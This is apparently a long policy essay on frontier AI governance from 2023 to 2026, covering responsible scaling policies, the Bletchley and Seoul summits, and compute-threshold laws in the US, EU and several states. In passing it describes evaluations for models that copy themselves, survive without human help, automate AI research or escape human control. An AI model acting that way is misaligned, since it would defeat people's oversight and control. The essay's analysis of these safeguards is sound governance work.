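On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman was on a world tour and had just spoken at University College London. The government's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats, which was unusual at the time, but Mowshowitz complained that the leaders had called for international cooperation on regulation without proposing a specific measure. Altman told an interviewer that very senior politicians had shown more interest in an international body than he expected. In June Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation.

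On 12 June the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but noted that only the UN's member states could create one. In October he used his own powers to appoint an expert advisory body instead.

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and develop risk-based policies, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They did not create an agency or limit the growth of compute or capability.

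Several governments and companies at the summit also agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The summit commissioned a scientific report under Yoshua Bengio, which grew into the *International AI Safety Report*. The testing and the report would both help prepare for a capability limit, which needs trusted tests and an agreed account of what models can do. Governments probably found the agency easier to discuss than the rate because diplomats already had a precedent for it and could support it in principle without choosing a number.

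### What OpenAI did in 2023

OpenAI was lobbying the European Union over its AI Act before publishing the post. Time magazine reported in June 2023, using documents from the European Commission, that OpenAI had argued in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently "high risk". The European Parliament's draft, approved in June, did not classify them that way. Lincoln Daily News reported that the draft would require systems like ChatGPT to disclose AI-generated content, help people recognise deepfakes and guard against illegal material.

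Two days after the May post, Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Later that week he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. OpenAI's lobbying was consistent with its view that today's systems needed only light regulation. Still, while it supported an agency that didn't exist, it was resisting parts of the most advanced AI law then in preparation.

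On 21 July, OpenAI and six other companies, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test new systems before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights from theft. Most of the commitments on particular models applied only to systems more powerful than those already on the market. The commitments resembled the first stage OpenAI had described for the agency, in which companies would voluntarily adopt some of its rules. None of the companies promised to train smaller models or to wait longer between them.

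Five days later, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared good practice. Most of the leading developers could have discussed a yearly limit there, but that was not among the forum's stated aims. Meta was not a founding member. In December, Fortune (2023) described a split in the industry between Meta and IBM, which promoted open-source AI, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

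OpenAI did more about the post's third part, the technical work of making superintelligence safe. In July it set up a team and promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. People familiar with the team later told Fortune that it never received that much. For the Bletchley summit, OpenAI described a new Preparedness team and a board run jointly with Microsoft. The board had to approve the release of models above a capability threshold and could delay a release, but it had no authority over how fast capability grew in training.

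In November, Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI was working on GPT-5. That month the board dismissed him and briefly replaced him with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear had written in September that if AI was moving at a speed of 10 and a pause meant 0, he would aim for "1-2 instead". The figure was rough and had no unit, but it was more specific than anything in OpenAI's post. Altman returned within days, and OpenAI did not adopt Shear's figure.

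## Company safety policies in place of growth limits, September 2023 to 2026

Two of the leading developers adopted responsible scaling policies in 2023, but no company set itself a yearly limit on compute growth. Under such a policy, a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities and promises to add safeguards, or stop, if the tests find them. Until then it can scale up as fast as it likes. Anthropic adopted the first of these policies on 19 September. A week later ARC Evals, the testing group that had advised Anthropic and is now called METR, published a general outline, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). OpenAI published its own version in December.

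### How the policies work

In METR's outline, a developer's commitments cover the dangerous abilities it could not handle safely, the safeguards it relies on, the tests that would give early warning, what it will do if a model exceeds the limits, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its word.

METR thought the developer of a model that could guide people through making a biological weapon would need monitoring and restrictions reliable enough to stop users from getting that help, and security good enough to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights. Without reliable monitoring and restrictions, METR thought, the developer should not let even its own staff use the model. If its security was inadequate, it should protect the weights as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security improved. METR expected some abilities, such as automating AI research,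 to need safeguards that nobody knew how to build, in which case a developer might commit to an indefinite pause.

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It put Claude 2 at level 2, for models that show only early signs of dangerous abilities. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or would succeed at half of a list of tasks that test whether it can copy itself and survive without human help. A model would also count as level 3 if it showed such an ability only after extra training that cost less than 1% of the original run, because someone who stole the model could do that training too.

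Anthropic's policy was to activate the next level's safeguards before continuing if a test showed warning signs. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, it would keep training paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the limit, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The policy allowed one large exception, for an extreme emergency in which a rogue state, for example, was scaling recklessly towards catastrophe.

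OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave each model separate grades for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act independently. Each risk was graded low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if every grade with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if every grade was high or lower.

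One of OpenAI's definitions of "critical" covered a model that could do AI research entirely by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the compute needed for a given result. OpenAI feared that such a model could start a runaway process of self-improvement, a worry close to the one behind a growth cap.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When to test | After every 4x rise in effective compute, and every three months | After any rise of more than 2x in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
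| When to stop training | A model comes close to the next safety level and the safeguards aren't ready | A model would be at "critical" risk even with safeguards |
| When to hold back a release | The safeguards for the model's level aren't ready | A model would be above "medium" risk even with safeguards |
| Who decides | The board approves changes to the policy, after consulting a separate trust | Company leaders, whom the board can overrule |

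The Federation of American Scientists, in *Scaling AI Safely*, found OpenAI's framework similar in structure to METR's outline but different in vocabulary. OpenAI avoided the word "scaling" because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without much more compute. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz preferred OpenAI's name to Anthropic's, which he thought was inaccurate.

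The thresholds were more contentious. One reader praised the framework in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, then withdrew most of the praise because the thresholds looked too high. Under OpenAI's rules, for instance, a model that could develop valuable attacks on well-defended computers without human help would rate only "high" in cybersecurity. OpenAI could keep developing it but would need better safeguards before releasing it.

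### Tests triggered by effective compute

These policies used growth in compute to schedule tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both measured growth in effective compute, so either a better algorithm or a larger training run could trigger a test. A strict growth cap would need the same unit. Anthropic estimated effective compute by tracking measures such as how well a model predicts text, then calculating how much compute older methods would have needed to do as well.

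If effective compute grows 15x a year (5x from larger runs and 3x from better algorithms), a 4x trigger requires testing about twice a year, because two 4x increases make 16x. A 2x trigger requires it about four times. Anthropic used the 4x trigger but also promised to test every three months, in which time effective compute would grow just under 2x. The two companies would therefore have tested about equally often, although Anthropic's compute trigger looks half as strict. If algorithms improved 6x a year instead, effective compute would grow 30x, and the 4x trigger would require testing about two and a half times a year and the 2x trigger about five times.

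These tests slow development only if a model triggers a warning. Anthropic designed its testing schedule so that training could continue during testing. It aimed for each test to give a warning while the model was still a 6x rise in effective compute away from real danger. In the worst case, a model would reach the warning level just after one test and would not be tested again until its effective compute had risen 4x, leaving a margin of 1.5x (6 ÷ 4).

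At 15x a year, the frontier grows by 1.5x in under two months. A single training run can grow by that much sooner. If a run at constant speed takes 60 days to reach the second test, it uses up the rest of the margin in another 30. Anthropic would have to finish its tests in those 30 days, though it warned that serious tests can take a long time. The margin also has to cover improvements made after training, and a single large one could use up all of it.

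Anthropic said that at higher safety levels it might test each time compute doubled. In the discussion under *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a commenter who had helped draft Anthropic's testing methods encouraged critics to examine whether a 4x increase in compute between tests was too large.

Tests could slow growth if all work stopped while they ran. If every 4x step required a one-month halt, including a halt to research on algorithms, growth in effective compute would fall from 15x a year to about 10x. To match a cap of 2x a year on raw compute, which allows effective compute to grow 6x, each halt would have to last about three months. Neither company proposed such halts. Their policies allowed unlimited growth before a warning and, if the safeguards weren't ready, no growth after one, whereas a growth cap would allow growth but limit its rate.

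### The dispute over pauses and laws

The argument over these policies peaked in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies to adopt that condition. He also argued that companies would give up future profits more readily than present ones, so it was easier to get promises about models that did not exist yet. Once most companies had made such promises, he wrote, governments could impose them on the rest.

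Hubinger's plan depended on research that nobody had finished. He thought testers could reliably find out whether a model could do something dangerous, but not whether it would choose to. For models that might be able to seize control, he wanted developers to stop scaling until they could prove that they understood how those models worked internally. He wanted the policies to leave an explicit gap for that requirement.

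One commenter replied that the real policies fell far short of this. They were vague about what would happen after a warning, and Anthropic had not yet defined level 4, the first level at which models might escape human control. The commenter would have been more sympathetic if supporters of the policies had also endorsed "a moratorium or a global compute cap". The commenter argued that METR and Anthropic made such measures less likely by treating them as unrealistic.

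That criticism applied less to Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher behind much of METR's outline. Christiano (2023) wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, and that a lasting, well-enforced global pause that also covered hardware would reduce risk further. He supported the policies because a pause looked politically difficult and he expected the policies to make good laws easier to pass. In his experience, the likely alternative to such policies was usually less action.

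Christiano also gave examples of what governments could already do, such as "limit the rate at which effective training compute of frontier models grows", so that society could adapt more smoothly and face fewer surprises. This cap would be stricter than one on compute alone because it also counts better algorithms. He did not suggest a rate, and he gave the idea one sentence, much as OpenAI's February post had.

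Christiano estimated that very good policies could cut the risk of catastrophe perhaps tenfold. A commenter called this "wild", arguing that the policies would probably lead to a pause of only a few years, and estimated that even a strong international treaty would reduce the risk only from about 60% to 50%. Christiano answered that if AI proved very hard to make safe, good policies would require a much longer pause. His estimate also assumed international regulation, so it is weak evidence of what voluntary promises could achieve.

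Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR present the idea, thought the policies could unite people who disagreed about the danger, because someone who expected no dangerous abilities soon could still accept a promise to stop if they appeared. He too said that regulation was necessary and should be stricter than what companies chose for themselves. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and Hubinger worked there, so two of the main defenders had a personal stake in the company.

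Simeon Campos, who works on AI safety standards, criticized the policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). In other dangerous industries, he argued, a company first sets an acceptable level of risk and then shows that its own risk is below that level. American nuclear reactor designs, for example, must keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Campos wanted AI developers to state a similar limit, such as a maximum chance of killing more than 1% of humanity. The scaling policies listed dangerous abilities but did not specify how much risk remained below the thresholds.

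Campos argued that AI companies could learn to calculate such a probability for a language model by trying, as the nuclear industry had when it faced the same problem. He also asked some forecasters and safety researchers for the yearly chance that a level 3 model would cause human extinction, and several gave answers above 1%, up to 5%. The sample was small and informal, but a company that published such a figure would find it harder to call its scaling responsible. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of Anthropic's policy with British government guidance by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likewise recommended risk thresholds that outsiders could verify.

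Campos's most important objection was to what he called the "white knight clause". METR had suggested that a developer might keep scaling past its own limits if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted the alternatives. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Campos argued that every company considers itself one of the good ones, so every company could use the exception. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weaker version of the clause.

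METR edited its page on 26 October to clarify that it did not consider the policies a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate global pause if the world could reliably achieve one. Defenders and critics therefore agreed about the ideal more than their argument suggested. They disagreed about whether weak company promises would lead to stronger laws or take their place.

### Seoul and the 2025 revisions

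In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to publish safety policies of this kind by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They would set limits above which they considered risks intolerable, and would not develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The companies chose their own limits and did not agree on a rate of compute growth. Late in 2024, *The current state of RSPs* listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the developers that already had something like a scaling policy.

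The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, still called for tests at each 4x increase in effective compute but lengthened the calendar interval between tests from three months to six. At 15x a year, effective compute grows almost 4x in six months, so the minimum fell from about four rounds of tests a year to about two.

OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. In the new version, OpenAI wrote that its models had until then been safe to release largely because they were not capable enough to be dangerous. Stronger models would need real safeguards, which cost money and time. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that the adjustment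 did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

These conditions are stricter than an unconditional exception, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them. A month later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

### Anthropic's change in 2026

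Anthropic gave up that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, called the new version the most significant update so far.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explained the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Askell and colleagues had modelled the same problem in 2019.

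Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone, but it has made some commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In 2023, one of Hubinger's critics had proposed such a division, with stricter rules for companies acting under an agreement, to show how much more safety an agreement could provide. Anthropic's version shows this, but it also reduced what the company promised to do alone.

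The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is largest for AI that automates research. It recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong case that even well-funded states could not steal it or use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and have at least one outside expert review its reports. These steps are useful, but a company could complete all of them and still be unable to make that case.

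The original promise was meant to put pressure on the developer. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who developed the idea with METR, describes the first aim as making companies work urgently on safeguards, because they could not train the next model without them. Anthropic considers this pressure a success of the earlier versions and wants to recreate it with public goals on which it will grade itself. But it does not treat the goals as hard commitments, and the main consequence of missing one would be embarrassment. The case for the change is strongest if a pause by one company alone would have made the world less safe, which nobody has tested.

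Version 3.0 does include a measure of how fast AI is progressing. Its threshold for automated research is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018–2024, into one. If effective compute ordinarily grows 15x a year, such a model would raise that to about 225x. With raw compute still growing 5x, algorithms would have to improve 45x a year. Effective compute would reach the old 4x trigger about every three months and use up the whole 6x safety margin in about four. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would add safeguards and report more. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, keeps this overall structure.

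### Whether the policies displaced growth caps

The policies would have displaced growth caps if someone ready to promote or adopt a cap had chosen a scaling policy instead. OpenAI is the best candidate, because it suggested limiting compute growth in February and May 2023 and then adopted a testing framework in December. The framework links to the February post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but does not include the post's limit on compute growth. However, OpenAI had not chosen a rate or publicly organised an agreement in the months between, so the framework had little to replace.

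The British government's guidance, which IAPS examined, asked companies for "responsible capability scaling", so the idea had reached officials within weeks. This supports Campos's fear that governments would adopt whatever the companies offered. But no government seems to have been considering a growth cap at the time, and campaigners' complaints were about a moratorium rather than a growth cap. They accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using the company's scaling policy to make a moratorium look extreme. This is evidence that the companies' policies hurt the case for a pause, which had organised supporters.

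Christiano's essay is evidence against the idea that company policies displaced growth limits, because it defends scaling policies and also suggests a growth limit. But Christiano spent his own time on the policies, and other researchers who might have worked out a cap may have done the same. There was little detailed work on slowing down. In September 2023, *Coordinated Pausing* identified little work on its subject beyond a few informal forum posts, and the most specific proposal for a growth cap, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, was itself a forum post.

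The lack of sponsors therefore explains why growth limits were not adopted better than displacement by company safety policies does, and the companies' incentives help explain why sponsors were lacking. A cap of 2x a year would have restricted the leading developers from its first year, and each would have needed the others to join. A scaling policy restricted a developer little until a test gave a warning, so a developer could adopt one alone. Anthropic kept its promise to pause in place for more than two years under those conditions, and withdrew it when it began to expect that it might have to pause alone.

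## Governments set compute thresholds, from October 2023

Since October 2023, the United States, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules that apply to an AI model once its training compute passes a stated threshold. None of these rules limits how fast compute or capability may grow. The closest any government came to a growth limit was a US export rule of January 2025, which set rising caps on the AI chips that most other countries could buy. The Commerce Department dropped it four months later.

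| Rule | Compute threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biological data) | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶, and a cost above $100 million | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, yearly audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed September 2024 |
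| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish safety protocols, report incidents | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Much the same, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | In force from January 2027 |

### The American executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order set the first working compute threshold anywhere, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

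Companies had to describe the training they were doing or planning, say who held the finished model's weights and explain how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Until the government wrote its own guidance, the reports had to cover tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or attacks on software, and whether it could copy itself.

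Under a separate threshold for hardware, anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and computing power. Such a cluster is equivalent to roughly 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and, at full theoretical speed, would reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. The government would have known where the largest training runs could happen as well as who was planning one. The order also required Commerce to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

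Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Act was a reasonable basis for demanding information, but the order did not let anyone block a training run. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, so no known model exceeded it when Biden signed the order.

Commerce proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Neither creating the threshold nor removing it required a vote in Congress. Trump has since set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models by executive order, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The scheme has no compute threshold and leaves the director of the National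 Security Agency to decide which models it covers.

### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*). The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Providers can contest the presumption, as the Commission's 2025 guidelines explain (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

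The Act formally sets a capability threshold, and a model's training compute determines whether its developer has to argue over whether the model meets it. In practice, the compute figure may matter more than the word "presumption" suggests. Caputo points out that the EU's AI Office can't examine every general-purpose model for dangerous abilities, and its staff can use a fixed cutoff to choose which ones to examine.

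Providers of these models must evaluate the risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. If they don't, the Commission can eventually order them to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. These powers apply to models that companies put on the European market, so a company could keep training larger models elsewhere.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, calls the 10²⁵ threshold an initial figure meant to capture the most advanced models. Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient, so that it reflects the state of the art.

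It is harder to say whether the threshold should rise or fall. If the aim is to cover only the very largest models, and compute grows 5x a year, it should have risen from 10²⁵ in mid-2024 to 2.5 × 10²⁶ in mid-2026. If the aim is to keep covering models as capable as those it first covered, and algorithms improve 3x a year, it should have fallen to about 1.1 × 10²⁴, which is 225 times lower. The Commission's description fits the first aim better, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

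### California's veto and second attempt

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before training such a model, a developer would have needed protection against theft, a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down promptly, including during training. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year.

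From 2027 a state agency could have changed the bill's compute threshold, while the $100 million cost threshold would only have been adjusted for inflation. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of a 10²⁶-operation training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At those prices, $100 million bought about 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 and would buy 3.2 × 10²⁶ in 2029. The cost threshold would then have determined which models the bill covered, and the effective compute threshold would have risen about 1.4x a year without any action by the agency. That is still far slower than frontier compute has been growing.

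*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reported that many technology companies, including OpenAI, opposed the bill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far* objected early on to a draft that also covered smaller models with performance "similar" to a 10²⁶ model, because regulators would decide what "similar" meant. That clause was meant to account for better algorithms, which let a model below the threshold match one above it. The final bill was clearer without the clause, but its coverage would have become less complete every year.

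Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he disagreed that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

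Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener, with the same threshold of 10²⁶, so the threshold was probably not what mattered most in 2024. The new law left out the earlier bill's requirements for audits and for the ability to shut a model down, as well as its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The veto followed objections from the technology industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), and those objections had mostly been about such duties.

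SB 53 is fairly precise about what it does require, in the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces:

- **Counting.** The 10²⁶ operations include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.
- **All frontier developers.** They publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.
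- **Developers with revenue above $500 million.** They also publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any major change within 30 days. Every three months or so they send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Developers choose their own capability thresholds, as they do under their responsible scaling policies. The main difference is that the state can now penalise a company for breaking its own published framework.

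Lawmakers removed some stronger provisions from earlier drafts. One draft would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Another would have let the Attorney General change which developers the law covered, but a yearly report replaced this power, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature. The Department of Technology must now advise lawmakers each year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definitions, and changing the threshold requires a new law.

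### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. As passed, it covered developers based on how much they spent on compute. Hochul agreed with lawmakers to replace this with the $500 million revenue test and to lower the penalties (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). In her memo, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Technology companies had also pressed for the cuts, Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amended Act gives the state's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules.

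Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The law is the first in the United States to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, endorsed the Illinois bill.

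These laws reach well beyond the three states, because each applies to any developer whose models people there can use. Mondaq's article describes the result as, in effect, a national standard. Federal action could end it quickly. Trump signed an order in December 2025 to discourage state AI laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill in Congress that would override such laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

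### Why governments did not limit growth

A compute threshold adds work for a developer mainly when the developer first crosses it. A company training its first model above 10²⁶ FLOP takes on new work, so some developers may stop just short of the threshold. A company whose largest run grows from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP has the same duties in California as before, and writes one more report for the new model. The threshold gives companies already above it no reason to slow down.

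The rules have a different purpose, which is to let governments see what companies are doing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2024 report by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, distinguished three ways a government could use compute. It could gain visibility by finding out who is training what. It could allocate compute by steering chips towards some projects or countries and away from others. And it could enforce rules, for example with chips designed not to work together in very large numbers.

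The report discussed slowing AI progress as one use of compute allocation, but did not recommend a yearly growth rate. Some of its contributors worked at OpenAI, which had suggested limiting compute growth a year earlier. The report warned that badly designed controls could damage privacy and the economy and concentrate power, and said controls should exclude small-scale computing.

Governments have mostly adopted the visibility part of these proposals. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should implement SB 53, explains why this appeals to lawmakers. A law that mainly produces evidence helps them avoid regulating so early that they may entrench the wrong policy, or so late that people are left exposed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, similarly calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for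 a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

This approach is weak because evidence alone doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model. No California law sets a standard that a model must meet before release, according to the forum post *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Newsom seems to have accepted part of this criticism after the summer's incidents. In September 2026 he asked state agencies to consider compulsory independent checks and emergency shutdown powers, and on 18 November the state published recommendations, not yet law, that included safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

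Legal authority is another reason. The US Constitution leaves commerce between states to Congress, and courts can strike down state laws that burden it too heavily. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy 2025), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that bills like those in California and New York risk doing so. A post for the Yale Journal on Regulation compares the bills with California's rules on pig farming, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2023. A farmer can build separate pens for pigs sold in California, but a developer can't afford to train a separate frontier model for each state.

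This objection is fairly weak against a law that requires published documents, since the same documents will do for every state, but it would be strong against a state cap on compute growth, which would limit the size of models available in the other 49 states. Only Congress could comfortably pass such a cap, and it has passed neither a frontier AI law nor any of the licensing bills that followed Altman's testimony.

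Companies also had much more to lose from a limit than from reporting rules. Filing a few reports costs very little compared with the roughly $500 million of compute in a frontier run. OpenAI's change of mind about state laws is consistent with this, although Illinois's audits are a real addition. The company may also have wanted the states to settle on one set of rules.

The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, an opinion piece, argues that fifty different sets of rules would give the lead to China, which gives its AI companies a single direction. Thresholds already fall more heavily on American developers, because they use more compute. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were below 10²⁶ in October 2025, according to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, even though American government tests had found them much easier to hijack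 than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A cap that missed Chinese companies would cause far more complaints than a small reporting duty that misses them. A cap would need China's agreement, so its supporters have mostly looked to treaties.

### Whether compute tracks risk

Heim and Koessler make the best case for compute thresholds, though they want them only as a first filter. Compute is easy to calculate and check, and it is hard to game because a company that cuts its compute to stay below the threshold usually gets a weaker model.

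Sara Hooker, who then ran the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that existing thresholds were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. She noted that some small models beat much larger ones released a year or so earlier, and that post-training, which takes little compute, could improve models. She also thought regulators were overconfident in predicting which abilities appear at which scale, since nobody had shown that anything in particular happens at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. If governments kept thresholds, she wanted them to adjust the thresholds to the models released each year and treat compute as one of several signs of risk.

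Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a newsletter article written the month after Newsom's veto, replies that without a threshold, a government would have to run expensive tests on thousands of models that obviously pose no danger, which would hurt start-ups most. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, often can't be measured until a model is public. The article suggests setting the threshold above the compute used for GPT-4 and below what GPT-5 was expected to need, testing every model above it, and raising the threshold again if the tests find nothing dangerous.

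GPT-5 then probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, so a threshold based on that expectation might have been set at the wrong level. This seems to support Hooker's doubts about prediction. But the article also says that governments could count the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even the compute a model uses when answering, and SB 53 now counts reinforcement learning.

This also partly answers Caputo's worry about laws based on pre-training scale. But SB 53 doesn't count compute that a finished model uses to reason, and the EU's phrase "computation used for its training" would include it only on a generous reading. Caputo notes that the EU law covers "models", while more of the risk now comes from systems and agents built from them. He proposes that regulators also monitor data, new algorithms and the compute models use to answer, and rely more on transparency.

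Another option is to regulate large AI developers as companies instead of regulating their models. A June 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment proposes this, much as governments regulate banks and insurers whose products change quickly. The revenue tests in the three state laws are a step toward this approach because they determine which companies have the heavier duties, but they would miss a well-funded start-up with no sales. In its comments to California's expert group, LawAI recommended combining compute thresholds with capability tests, exemptions and periodic reviews, which is roughly the approach the laws have taken.

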